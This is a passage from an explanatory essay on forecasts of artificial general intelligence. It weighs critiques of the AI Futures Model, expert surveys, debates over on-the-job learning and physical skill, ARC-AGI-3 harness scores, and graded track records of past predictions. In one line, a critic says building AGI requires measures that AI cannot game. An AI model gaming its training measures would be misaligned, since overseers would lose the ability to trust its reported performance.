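The model may instead have been roughly right, and METR's uncertain estimate too high. Filtering the simulations excludes this possibility because it treats the 1.7 as a fact. Suppose, for illustration, that METR would report such a figure 80% of the time if it were true and 15% of the time if it were not. Someone who had given the figure a 4% chance of being true should then raise that to 18%, while someone who had given it 20% should raise that to 57%. How much to update therefore depends on how seriously one took the model in August. Its makers had good reason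 not to take the 4% literally, since it depended on many guesses, but the same doubt applies to the February 2027 date that the filtered model produces.

The other methods in the table reduce the dependence on this model, but not on evidence from Anthropic, which is the source of the staff estimates, the automation data and the evidence of faster progress. This isn't a flaw in principle, because SAR needs to arrive at only one company, but an error in the Anthropic evidence would affect nearly every row.

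**What automating tasks would achieve.** In September, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan objected to reading Anthropic's automation data as a sign that an explosion is approaching. AI now writes nearly all the code at many software companies, yet products have reached users only moderately faster. Narayanan expects the same in research, with AI taking over any task people can specify and people keeping the essential but hard-to-define work in between. Anthropic's share at the chart's highest level of automation was still zero. If Narayanan is right, extending the lower levels to 100% would not give the date of SAR. METR's finding that progress has doubled is a partial answer, because it measures the resulting models rather than the share of tasks AI performs. But it cannot show whether the last tasks left to people will be the hardest to automate.

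In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, the blogger titotal (2025) examined the code and methods behind *AI 2027*'s dates. A central objection was that the superexponential curve for time horizons was unjustified. After Lifland revised the model in June 2025, titotal found that most of the objections still applied.

With such a curve, the forecast date can depend mostly on the curve's assumed shape and very little on AI's present ability. On the curve described earlier, whose doublings start at 3.6 months and shrink by 10% each time, the horizon takes 19 months to grow from 16 hours to a work year. Starting from 16 seconds, which is 3,600 times lower, it takes only 31 months. If the doubling time stayed at 3.6 months, the same change in starting point would lengthen the wait from 25 months to 68.

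Lifland and Kokotajlo agreed that titotal had found some mistakes and paid a $500 bounty. They maintained that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility and that their model was still the least bad one available. They also defended the curve on theoretical grounds, arguing that if AI will eventually outperform people at tasks of every length, its horizon relative to that of people must become infinite at some point. This supports a curve that steepens eventually, but not a particular rate or starting date. *The practical value of flawed models* also expressed distrust of the curve and described running the group's code with the curve's probability set to about zero, but still argued that imperfect models can be useful.

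The December revision partly supported the critics, since corrections to the model moved its date more than the new evidence did. The criticism applies less to the forecasts of late 2026, because uplift has replaced time horizons as the preferred method and a straight-line extrapolation gives a similar SAR date. The weak point of these forecasts is now the accuracy of the Anthropic evidence rather than the shape of the curve.

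Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, argues that AI's self-improvement loop would need to be 5 to 10 times stronger even to sustain itself, let alone run away. Naam argues that keeping up the present pace takes exponentially more resources and that ideas get harder to find, so companies may need better AI just to avoid slowing down.

Suppose the feedback loop is weak, so that each improvement helps researchers produce another one a fifth as large. The total gain is then 1 + 0.2 + 0.04 + …, or 1.25 times the original improvement. If each improvement is instead a tenth as large as the one before, the total is 1.11 times the original. In both cases AI would help research, but progress would still depend on people and compute. Runaway progress would require each improvement to lead to another at least as large.

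Naam wrote this in September and also argued that there was no sign of runaway acceleration. METR's November estimate weakens the second argument, at least for Anthropic, although a single doubling of the pace is not runaway acceleration. Naam replied that METR's report had redactions and that the results at OpenAI and Google were much weaker. Naam also acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that better data could change the conclusion.

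Naam's argument only partly conflicts with the 2027 forecast. SAR could arrive that year without a runaway feedback loop if AI's research taste keeps improving at its recent pace. A weak loop would matter most after that, when the forecast depends on automated researchers making rapid progress toward TED-AI.

Tadepalli disputes the last step, from excelling at AI research to matching experts in every other field. METR studied AI's effect on AI research, so its findings are not evidence that the first would soon lead to the second. People who expect AGI much later often accept that AI may automate AI research, but think progress in other fields will be slower because it depends on data that takes a long time to collect. The AI Futures Model treats TED-AI as a later milestone on the same path as SAR. If that is wrong, SAR could arrive in 2027 and AGI much later.

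### A simpler model

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, so it is hard to tell which assumptions produce the early dates. A researcher at METR built a version with eight, described in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). In the median simulation, automation of AI research passes 99% in late 2032. In most simulations, AI software is 1,000 to 10 million times as efficient by 2035, and research output is 300 to 3,000 times as high.

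METR describes the simpler model's assumptions as deliberately conservative. The model does not require AI to automate coding completely or to develop superhuman research taste. The AI Futures Model relied on both for its fastest timelines, which at the time predicted superintelligence by about mid-2031. Removing both assumptions did not push the forecast for transformative AI back by decades.

The 2032 date depends on compute and algorithms continuing to improve at their early 2026 rates, so a slowdown in compute growth around 2030 would delay it. The note predates METR's assessment of Anthropic by nine months, so it does not include the evidence that moved the AI Futures Project's forecast to 2027.

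## Whether present methods can reach general ability

Every forecast of AGI by 2030 assumes that AI will soon gain abilities it still lacked in late 2026. Larger models, more reinforcement learning and ordinary engineering might provide them. If not, AGI will require new methods, and reaching it by 2030 will depend on AI speeding up the research needed to find them. Anyone who rejects both possibilities should expect AGI after 2030, even if compute and benchmark scores are growing quickly.

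### The case for present methods

In *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement*, the blogger invertedpassion (2026) describes how AI companies teach models new kinds of work. A data company picks a narrow job, such as arranging a debt-financed takeover of a foreign firm, and hires an expert to design a simulated workplace with documents, spreadsheets and rules for scoring the result. AI companies buy thousands of these environments and use them to train models with reinforcement learning. The industry that makes the environments has reached about $10 billion, and AI agents could take over parts of its work, such as interviewing the experts. None of this requires a scientific discovery, so if the method works for most office jobs, reaching AGI depends largely on money and time.

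Methods developed for one field have also worked in others. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on a podcast, gives two examples in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026). Researchers invented the Transformer to translate text, and it proved just as good at predicting text in general and generating images. They first developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming, and those models are now useful in many other fields.

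If both of these fall short, AI might still find the missing method. Present models would then only need to become good enough at AI research, which consists largely of the programming and experiments they already do best.

### What the AAAI survey asked

Most AI researchers surveyed for *Future of AI Research*, a March 2025 report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), doubted that scaling up current AI approaches would achieve AGI. Of the 475 respondents, 76% thought this "unlikely" or "very unlikely", according to *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*. About 67% of respondents were academics and 19% worked for companies. According to The Decoder, 53% were in North America. The Decoder also says that the panel of 24 researchers behind the report found AI weak at long-term planning, continuous learning, causal reasoning and dealing with the physical world.

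The question covered all current approaches, although some press reports, such as Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree*, described it as one about large language models. The doubt was therefore broader than the headlines suggested. But the question was only about scaling those approaches up, and it did not mention a date. Someone who expected researchers to find the missing idea in 2027 would have answered "very unlikely" but could still have forecast AGI before 2030.

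Two prominent researchers combine these views. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, told Patel in October 2025 that the remaining problems were "tractable" but difficult and that AGI was still a decade away, which implies a date around 2035, fifteen years before the median LEAP expert's. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, said a month later that the age of scaling was giving way to an age of research, as *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) reports. By then he had raised $3 billion for a company called Safe Superintelligence.

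The phrase "current approaches" would also refer to different methods if the question were asked today. The panel worked between summer 2024 and spring 2025, when reasoning models were only a few months old, and it is unclear whether respondents had them in mind.

### Learning on the job

A new employee becomes more useful over months of corrections and small discoveries, but a language model's parameters normally stay fixed while people use it. It therefore loses what it worked out in one session unless software saves a record. Patel was the best-known person arguing that this limitation would delay AGI, and in June 2025 he called it "a huge bottleneck".

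*Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel, 2025) argued that the market for training environments was a sign that AGI was not close. If AI would soon learn the way people do, nobody would need to teach it in advance how to use a web browser or build a financial model in Excel. *What are we scaling?* (2025), a summary of the same essay, adds an argument from revenue. Office workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, and AI companies' revenue was orders of magnitude smaller. Patel attributed the gap to what the models couldn't do rather than to slow adoption. He expected human-level learning on the job to take another five to ten years after the first promising results.

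Nathan Lambert, a researcher who trains open language models, replied in the newsletter Interconnects that this is "a systems problem rather than a learning problem". The model doesn't have to change if software can give it the right records at the start of each task. For example, an assistant for a newsletter could read every past issue and figures on how well each did.

A benchmark result from September 2026 partly supports Lambert. ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so the player must work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for two versions of the *harness*, the software that runs the model. One carries forward only the notes the model writes. The other also preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long conversations.

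| Reasoning effort | Score with notes only | Score with reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

In *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, Constantin (2026) treats the difference as a reason to discount the higher scores. For forecasting, it is better seen as support for Lambert's side, because the model's parameters were the same in both columns and better memory alone made up most of the shortfall. However, a game is far shorter than a job. An employee learns about a client or a colleague's taste over years, and much of that knowledge is never written down. In November 2026, Patel still said that GPT-6 couldn't be his video editor.

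### Learning from few examples

François Chollet, who created the ARC benchmarks and co-founded ARC Prize, judges intelligence by how efficiently a system learns something new. ARC Prize therefore defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. In 2024 Chollet said that OpenAI had set back progress toward AGI by five to ten years. *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) presents this remark as a criticism of the industry's preoccupation with language models.

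Language models have since done very well on Chollet's own tests. GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of ARC-AGI-3's levels. The best entry in the competition on the older ARC-AGI-2 puzzles scored 91.25% in December 2026, up from 24.03% a year earlier (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). As of September 2026, ARC Prize holds that its benchmarks measure the "residual gap" between AI and AGI and have to get harder as AI improves.

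The count of actions leaves out everything Astra learned before it saw the games. Sutskever complained in 2025 that models generalize "dramatically worse than people" even after far more practice, and good results on one type of puzzle cannot refute that. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, calls Astra an impressive system in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026). He is especially pleased that it writes down a game's rules as explicit symbols, but says the key question is how robust this ability is.

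Kokotajlo expects the need for so much data to "melt away" once AI has automated AI research. That may be right, but it is a prediction about what future researchers will discover, so it isn't evidence that present methods suffice.

### Slow or unclear feedback

Reinforcement learning needs a score for each attempt. A model can attempt a programming problem thousands of times in a day, but nobody can test thousands of business strategies if each takes five years to succeed or fail.

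Science has the same difficulty, which Dwarkesh Podcast's *Terence Tao* (2026) illustrates with the discovery of how the planets move. Confirming a correct idea can take decades or longer, and meanwhile the better theory may make worse predictions than the one it will replace. A system that learned only from the accuracy of its predictions could therefore reject the right idea. Patel's 2026 interview with Grant Sanderson, who makes educational math videos, gives a delay of up to a century for conceptual breakthroughs.

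The evidence from 2026 mostly supports the doubters. AI systems have improved on METR's judgment tasks, but from a low level, and the philosopher Toby Ord finds "very little evidence" that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved a famous open problem without that ability. That result shows that a system can do a lot with questions people have posed, but an automated researcher would also have to choose some of its own.

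Training environments partly get around the problem of slow feedback. They score a model's work using an expert's rules, so the model can learn from that person's judgment immediately instead of waiting years for the outcome. This works to the extent that experts can put their judgment into rules, and it can't easily teach a model to judge better than they do.

### Reliability over long projects

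The AAAI panel listed long-term planning among AI's weaknesses, and Marcus expects Astra to have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. A small error rate matters more in a long project, because one unnoticed mistake can spoil everything built on it. If an agent makes such a mistake in 1% of its steps, it has a 90% chance of completing ten steps without one, but only a 37% chance of completing a hundred.

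The best reply is that time horizons have grown quickly, including at 80% reliability, as agents have become better at noticing and fixing their own mistakes. But people still have to check the results. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) cites a study, reported by Ars Technica in October, in which programmers with AI agents produced more code but no more finished software because human review took up the time they saved. More reliable agents would need less review, so reliability can remain the limiting factor even when AI writes nearly all the code.

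### Physical skill

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, thinks large language models will not lead to human-level AI. He left Meta to build *world models*, systems that learn to predict what will happen in their surroundings and what their own actions will change. Dina (2026) reports on this work at LeCun's company, AMI Labs, in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*.

LeCun repeated the argument in Seoul on October 12, 2026. According to 凤凰网's *AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), a Chinese news report, he pointed out that a teenager learns to drive with a few hours of practice, while no company has built a car that can drive itself everywhere. LeCun accepts that language models are excellent at programming and mathematics, where the next step is fairly predictable. He says that most of the physical world is much less predictable.

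LeCun supported this in a later interview with a calculation, which *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能* (杨, 2026) relays from Chinese coverage. The public text on the internet comes to 20–30 trillion fragments of about three bytes each, or somewhat under 100 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has taken in about two megabytes a second through the eyes, or 115 terabytes in total. LeCun concludes that training on text alone can never produce human-level AI.

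The calculation is less decisive than it looks. People who are blind from birth develop normal intelligence without this visual data, so its volume can't be essential. The leading models also train on images as well as text. And if a small child really takes in as much data as a language model, it is harder to argue that AI learns inefficiently because it needs much more data than a child does.

How much physical skill matters also depends on the milestone. HLMI requires it, but LEAP's AGI and TED-AI do not. LeCun's concession about programming and mathematics matters because automated AI research would need those skills most. Even if he is right about driving and housework, AI could still take over AI research within a few years.

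### From AI research to other fields

An AI that excels at AI research still has to become, or build, one that excels at law, medicine and management. The AI Futures Project treats this as another research problem, while people who expect AGI late object that solving it depends on data from outside AI research. Tadepalli thinks hard-to-check tasks could plausibly be a bottleneck but has not studied the question closely enough to take a firm position.

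Waiting for results from real workplaces could add years even if research became extremely fast. Suppose that matching experts in every field would take ten years at the present pace, with five years spent on research and five on waiting for those results. Making the research ten times as fast would reduce the total to 5.5 years, and speeding it up further could not bring the total below five.

Patel answers with a study he helped fund, comparing public training datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress in pretraining (the stage when a model learns to predict text) than better designs did. But the data improved mainly because researchers filtered text more carefully and generated synthetic text, and machine learning researchers can do both without knowing anything about law or medicine. If this holds generally, automated researchers could improve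 the data too.

This evidence does not cover reinforcement learning, the most disputed stage of training and the source of much recent progress. The environments for it depend on experts whom data companies hire one occupation at a time. AI companies still pay for that expertise, which suggests they can't get all of it from data they already have. The objection would become much weaker if models trained on a few hundred occupations also performed well in occupations they weren't trained on.

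Lambert is skeptical for a different reason. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (Lambert, 2026), he agrees that AI will be superhuman at engineering large computer systems within a few years. He expects this to make experiments much easier, but not to make the resulting models "dramatically different in nature".

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Kokotajlo discussed the same step in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), published on November 27. They disagree about how far AI could improve itself with a fixed supply of chips and real-world data. Erdil gives a 10–20% chance that such self-improvement produces a huge leap within three years, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, although he expects that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game sold on Steam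 and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, argues that the missing data may not matter much. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he says that even a system trained entirely inside a data center could have abilities that people would have very little chance of competing with. This is a strong reason to take such a system seriously, but it doesn't show that AGI would arrive early, because a system could outcompete people at strategy and engineering and still be worse than a good nurse or wedding planner at their jobs.

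### Capability and adoption

*AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that AI will spread through the economy slowly, as earlier general technologies did. Organizations have to redesign jobs, check the results and decide who is responsible for mistakes, and better models don't remove most of that work. In a July 2026 keynote, published as *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026), Narayanan said that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work, though he allowed that recursive self-improvement could be an exception to the general framework.

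This argument is compatible with an early date for AGI. The forecasts are mostly about what AI can do, so TED-AI could arrive in 2027 and most offices still look much the same in 2030. Slow adoption would barely delay the research loop, because an AI company can use a new model in its own work as soon as training ends. It could still delay AGI indirectly by reducing the revenue that pays for more compute and limiting how much AI companies learn from real workplaces.

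Slow adoption also makes it harder to judge what AI can do. AI companies' revenue could be modest because AI lacks important abilities, as Patel argues, or because customers are slow to adopt it. Similarly, code review in the October coding study may be slow because AI's code is unreliable or because companies have not reorganized around it. Revenue growth of 5.5-fold a year in 2026 suggests that customers adopt AI quickly once it is useful to them, which fits Patel's explanation somewhat better.

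### Why Patel changed his mind

Early in 2026, Patel would have said superintelligence was "at least the better part of a decade" away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), published on November 13, he wrote that AI could match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He now expects AI to be at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030.

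Patel's main reason is AI's progress in mathematics. He had wondered why models that knew so much didn't connect ideas from different fields, and in 2026 they began to do so on a large scale. He thinks this ability suits AI research even better than mathematics. Mathematicians want new concepts and deeper understanding, while an AI company mostly wants a method that improves its next model, whether or not anyone can explain why it works. Patel cites a friend, the AI researcher Sholto Douglas, who argues that people could have invented the Transformer two years earlier. Many of its ingredients were already known, so a system that kept trying combinations of known ideas might have found it sooner.

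He also relies on figures from the companies. Besides METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed, he cites Anthropic's report that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research work in August, up from less than 1% in February. At OpenAI, the tenth of researchers who used coding agents most increased their use from about $1,000 a day to more than $7,000 over the summer.

Patel stands by his earlier view about learning on the job. He still considers GPT-6 a narrow intelligence that is worse than people at almost everything, but he now expects automated researchers to fix this. He thinks they could make as much progress in one year as was made in the roughly six years between GPT-3 and GPT-6. At that pace, human-level learning on the job, which he once estimated would take five to ten years, would take 10 to 20 months.

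Cindy Wu objected to the essay on X, arguing that most of the work of building AGI lies in turning vague goals into measures that AI can't game. Patel replied that good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen and how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. But ARC-AGI-3 measures something close to the second, and GPT-6 Astra outdid the median person on nearly all its levels. Almost three months later, Patel said that GPT-6 couldn't edit his videos. AI can evidently reach a human level on a sensible measure of learning and still be unable to learn an ordinary job. Automated researchers would need better measures, and developing them may require the slow feedback from real work that Patel hopes these researchers can do without.

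## How past forecasts have fared

Patel moved his forecast dates earlier because AI's progress in mathematics surprised him. AI has also improved faster than some other forecasters expected and more slowly than others expected. Their track records are indirect evidence about whose AGI dates deserve trust.

### Scoring a forecast

Forecasters often measure accuracy with the Brier score. For a question with a yes-or-no answer, it is:

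Brier score = (f − o)²

Here f is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst possible one scores 1, and answering 50% to everything scores 0.25. In 2022, a group of superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. AI reached that standard in July 2025, so their score on that question was (0.023 − 1)², or 0.95. AI experts had given 8.6% and scored 0.84.

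Exaggerating doesn't improve a forecaster's expected score. If a forecaster believes the chance of an event is p but states it as f, the expected score is p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f², which is lowest, and therefore best, when f equals p. But a single bad score proves little, because an event with a true probability of 2.3% still happens about once in 43 tries.

Nobody can score most AGI forecasts yet, and AGI's absence so far is only weak evidence of which forecasters are more accurate. Suppose one person gave AGI a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2026 and another gave it 1%. If it doesn't arrive by then, their squared errors will be 0.01 and 0.0001, both close to the perfect score of 0. The best substitute is to check how well the same people, or people like them, did on questions whose answers are now known.

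### The early record

In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Critics of early AGI dates still cite this failed prediction, but one famous mistake doesn't show how accurate forecasters have been in general.

In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala published a study of 95 dated predictions of human-level AI, going back to 1950. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years after the prediction, and the experts' dates looked much like everyone else's. If people choose dates far enough away to avoid embarrassment but close enough to be interesting, those dates contain little information about AI. Two of today's best-known median forecasts also fall in that range. AI researchers gave 2047 in 2023, and LEAP's experts gave 2050 in 2026, both 24 years ahead. That could be a coincidence, and the pattern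 doesn't show whether such dates are too early or too late.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) gave 80 superforecasters and 89 experts four months to make forecasts and debate them in teams. It ended on October 31, 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) reports that the median superforecaster expected "advanced AI" in 2060 and the median AI expert in 2046, although only nine AI experts answered. To count as advanced AI, a system had to pass a two-hour Turing test, answer questions from many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and learn a difficult Atari game quickly.

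Some of the shorter-term questions now have answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened:

| Milestone | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
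| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress on all four outcomes, and the superforecasters did so by more. If the ratios between the columns are multiplied, the four outcomes together come out about 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. That overstates the experts' advantage because the outcomes are not independent. Language models improved faster than expected, which affected all four.

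The experts may also have done better on AI because they expected more technological progress in general. On climate technology, where progress was slow, this expectation made their forecasts worse. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 and the experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Across all 38 questions with known answers, the two groups were about equally accurate.

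Neither group's individual members beat a simple program that continued the existing trend. Many of the questions were about quantities that change slowly, which suits such a program. Still, the result modestly supports extrapolation over unaided judgment, at least for forecasts a few years ahead.

The institute also compared participants' accuracy with their views on long-term risks, including the risk from AI, and found correlations that were all close to zero. Because the test covered risk and not AGI dates, it does not show whether the more accurate participants expected AGI sooner. A question about AGI itself will resolve in 2030. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and AI experts a 9% chance, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by then that AGI exists.

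Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of debate between experts and superforecasters did not materially change either group's views on existential risk. In the tournament, the two groups' dates for advanced AI were 14 years apart. By spring 2026, LEAP's experts and superforecasters gave AGI dates only three years apart. The definitions and participants differ, but events may have narrowed the gap more than arguments did.

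### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

A survey by the AI Digest, which publishes explanations of AI trends, allows a more direct comparison of accuracy and timelines. Around the start of 2025, 421 people forecast where AI would stand at the end of the year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports the results:

| Measure | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems; human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
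| SWE-bench Verified (fixing problems in real software) | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath (very hard math problems) | 40% | 41% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

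The benchmark forecasts were good overall, with one clear overestimate and two underestimates. The biggest proportional errors were in revenue, which was almost twice the forecast, and public concern, which was less than a third of the forecast level.

Respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 had predicted higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later. Their predictions were slightly less accurate, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Half of the survey's respondents expected HLMI by 2030 and 90% by 2040, so the comparison includes few people who would agree with LEAP's median of 2050.

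Todd's October 2026 comparison covers a wider range of people. It draws on LEAP's forecasts, including Todd's own, and on public statements by company leaders. The table combines Todd's figures with the time-horizon forecasts that the Forecasting Research Institute collected in spring 2026.

| Measure | Forecasts for the end of 2026 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd 32%; most others lower | 94% by September 2026 |
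| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) | Todd 23%; experts, superforecasters and the public lower on average | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Public 3 hours; experts 3.4; superforecasters 3.5; Todd 6 | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, and that experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. When they said something would happen within six months, it typically took six to 18 months. The time-horizon forecasts don't fit this ranking, since the superforecasters' median was a little higher than the experts'.

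Those forecasts look especially cautious because the best measured horizon was already 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview before the survey closed. Even at the older, slower rate of one doubling every seven months, the horizon would then pass six hours by the end of the year.

Todd argued in a March 2025 article that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility, so the conclusion that nearly everyone underestimated the pace of progress suits Todd's position. But Todd also reports missing on some forecasts. Three of Todd's forecasts fell within their stated ranges, and two were far too low. A forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may turn out too high.

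Todd attributes many of the low forecasts to uncertainty in early 2025 about whether the faster progress since 2024 would last. Todd often chose a figure halfway between the old rate and the new one, which was reasonable but proved too low when the faster rate continued. Saying that almost everyone forecast too low would be an overstatement, though, because the AI Digest's respondents expected FrontierMath to reach 40% by the end of 2025 and were almost exactly right.

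### The mathematics case

The largest known forecasting error concerns the Millennium Prize problems, seven math problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute named in 2000, offering $1 million for each. The median respondent to AI Impacts' December 2024 survey did not expect AI to solve a problem of that rank until about 2054. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI says it cracked Navier-Stokes, one of math's grand challenges*, reported the first AI solution on September 8, 2026, which was 21 months after the survey. It was for the Navier-Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions.

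LEAP's experts did slightly better. In its first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, their median forecast was a 10% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium problem by 2027, and a 60% chance by 2040. Todd gave 7% for the end of 2027, for a Brier score of 0.86. He had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers, such as those in FrontierMath, and having original ideas. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was among the few to predict the advance, in July 2025, and Gary Marcus called his prediction "pure fantasy".

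Some people had said in advance that this achievement would change their minds. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years ago even skeptical computer scientists would have said that the time to panic was when AI solved Millennium problems. He objects to skeptics who now say they always expected such results and propose a harder test. Anyone who did treat the problems as a warning sign should either expect powerful AI sooner or explain why the sign was a bad one.

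Mathematics suits reinforcement learning unusually well because computers can check many proofs, which may explain why AI solved a Millennium problem while it still struggled with ordinary jobs. A forecaster might have assumed that AI would need nearly human-level general ability first, and the AI Impacts surveys put HLMI and the mathematics milestone only seven years apart. The researchers were therefore wrong about the order of events as well as their speed, and an error about the order doesn't show how far to move the AGI date.

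### How closely events have followed *AI 2027*

Most forecasts give one number, but *AI 2027* describes a sequence of events, so its pace can be compared with that of real progress. For example, it predicted that leading AI companies would be worth $500 billion in June 2025, two months after its publication. OpenAI reached that valuation in October, six months after publication, so by this measure progress moved at a third of the predicted speed.

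AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) estimated that overall progress was at about 65% of the pace the scenario predicted. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead, at $20 billion a year compared with a predicted $18 billion. The scenario also predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. The 65% figure is an average across categories. Averaging the 15 individual predictions instead gives 75%, but seven of those are about compute.

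By August 2026, the estimate had risen to 70–90%, according to the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. The authors' largest error was predicting that public attention to AI would rise, since the survey they had chosen to measure it showed no increase. The scenario also predicted that China would merge its AI projects into a national effort by mid-2026, which had not happened. The leading American companies had not reached the predicted level of security either.

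An outside check gives a similar impression. *AI 2027 Tracker* (2026) followed 53 predictions and in April 2026 counted 27 as confirmed, ahead of schedule or on track, and four as behind. Those 27 are 51% of all the predictions, but 87% of the 31 with a clear verdict. The other 22 were either too early to test or only beginning to show signs of coming true.

Later evidence on *AI 2027* is mixed. Lifland and colleagues calculate that, if METR's estimate for Anthropic is right, AI's contribution to the pace of research in November was five months ahead of the scenario. In the same month, Naam calculated that the tasks in the scenario were more than 100 times as long as those that AI inside OpenAI and Google could complete with 80% reliability. Anthropic may be well ahead of the other two companies, but a gap that large also suggests that the scenario predicted progress on tests and in research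 better than it predicted AI's ability to finish everyday work unaided.

AI 2027 contains many checkable predictions, and its authors deserve credit for making them and for reporting where they went wrong. But the scenario's most disputed claims are that AI will take over AI research in 2027 and become superintelligent within months. Accurate predictions about 2025 and 2026 make the authors more credible, but they don't test those claims.

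The same limitation applies to Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, which predicted AGI by 2027. A scorecard with the same title, *Situational Awareness* (2026), rates three of the essay's eight major predictions as on track and four as undecided. It rates the other, that open models would fall out of contention, as clearly wrong.

### Forecasts that were too early

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. AI has since made radiologists more productive but has not replaced them, and *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong* (Bolt, 2026) reports that Hinton has admitted the mistake. He based his prediction about the whole job on one task, reading scans, but radiologists also advise other doctors and perform procedures.

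Self-driving cars arrived late for a different reason. A car that handles ordinary trips well can still fail in rare situations, and those failures matter most, so demonstrations came years before a reliable product. In 2019 Elon Musk said Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year, but the company did not begin carrying paying passengers in them until June 2025, and then only in part of one city. A forecaster who treats the first impressive result as proof that an ability has arrived can predict AGI too early in the same way.

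Leaders of AI companies have missed dates too. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists 11 prominent predictions, five of which had been settled by September 2026. Only the prediction that AI would win a Mathematical Olympiad gold medal came true. Besides Hinton's, the failed predictions were Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's that agents would join the workforce in 2025.

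This seems to contradict Todd's finding that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, partly because counting hits and misses treats a prediction that comes true a year late the same as one that never comes true. Amodei's date was wrong, but by 2026 AI was writing nearly all the code at many software companies. Musk's prediction, if it meant that AI would be better than people at everything, was still false a year after its deadline. Another of Amodei's predictions has not reached its deadline. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* quotes him as expecting AI better than "almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027.

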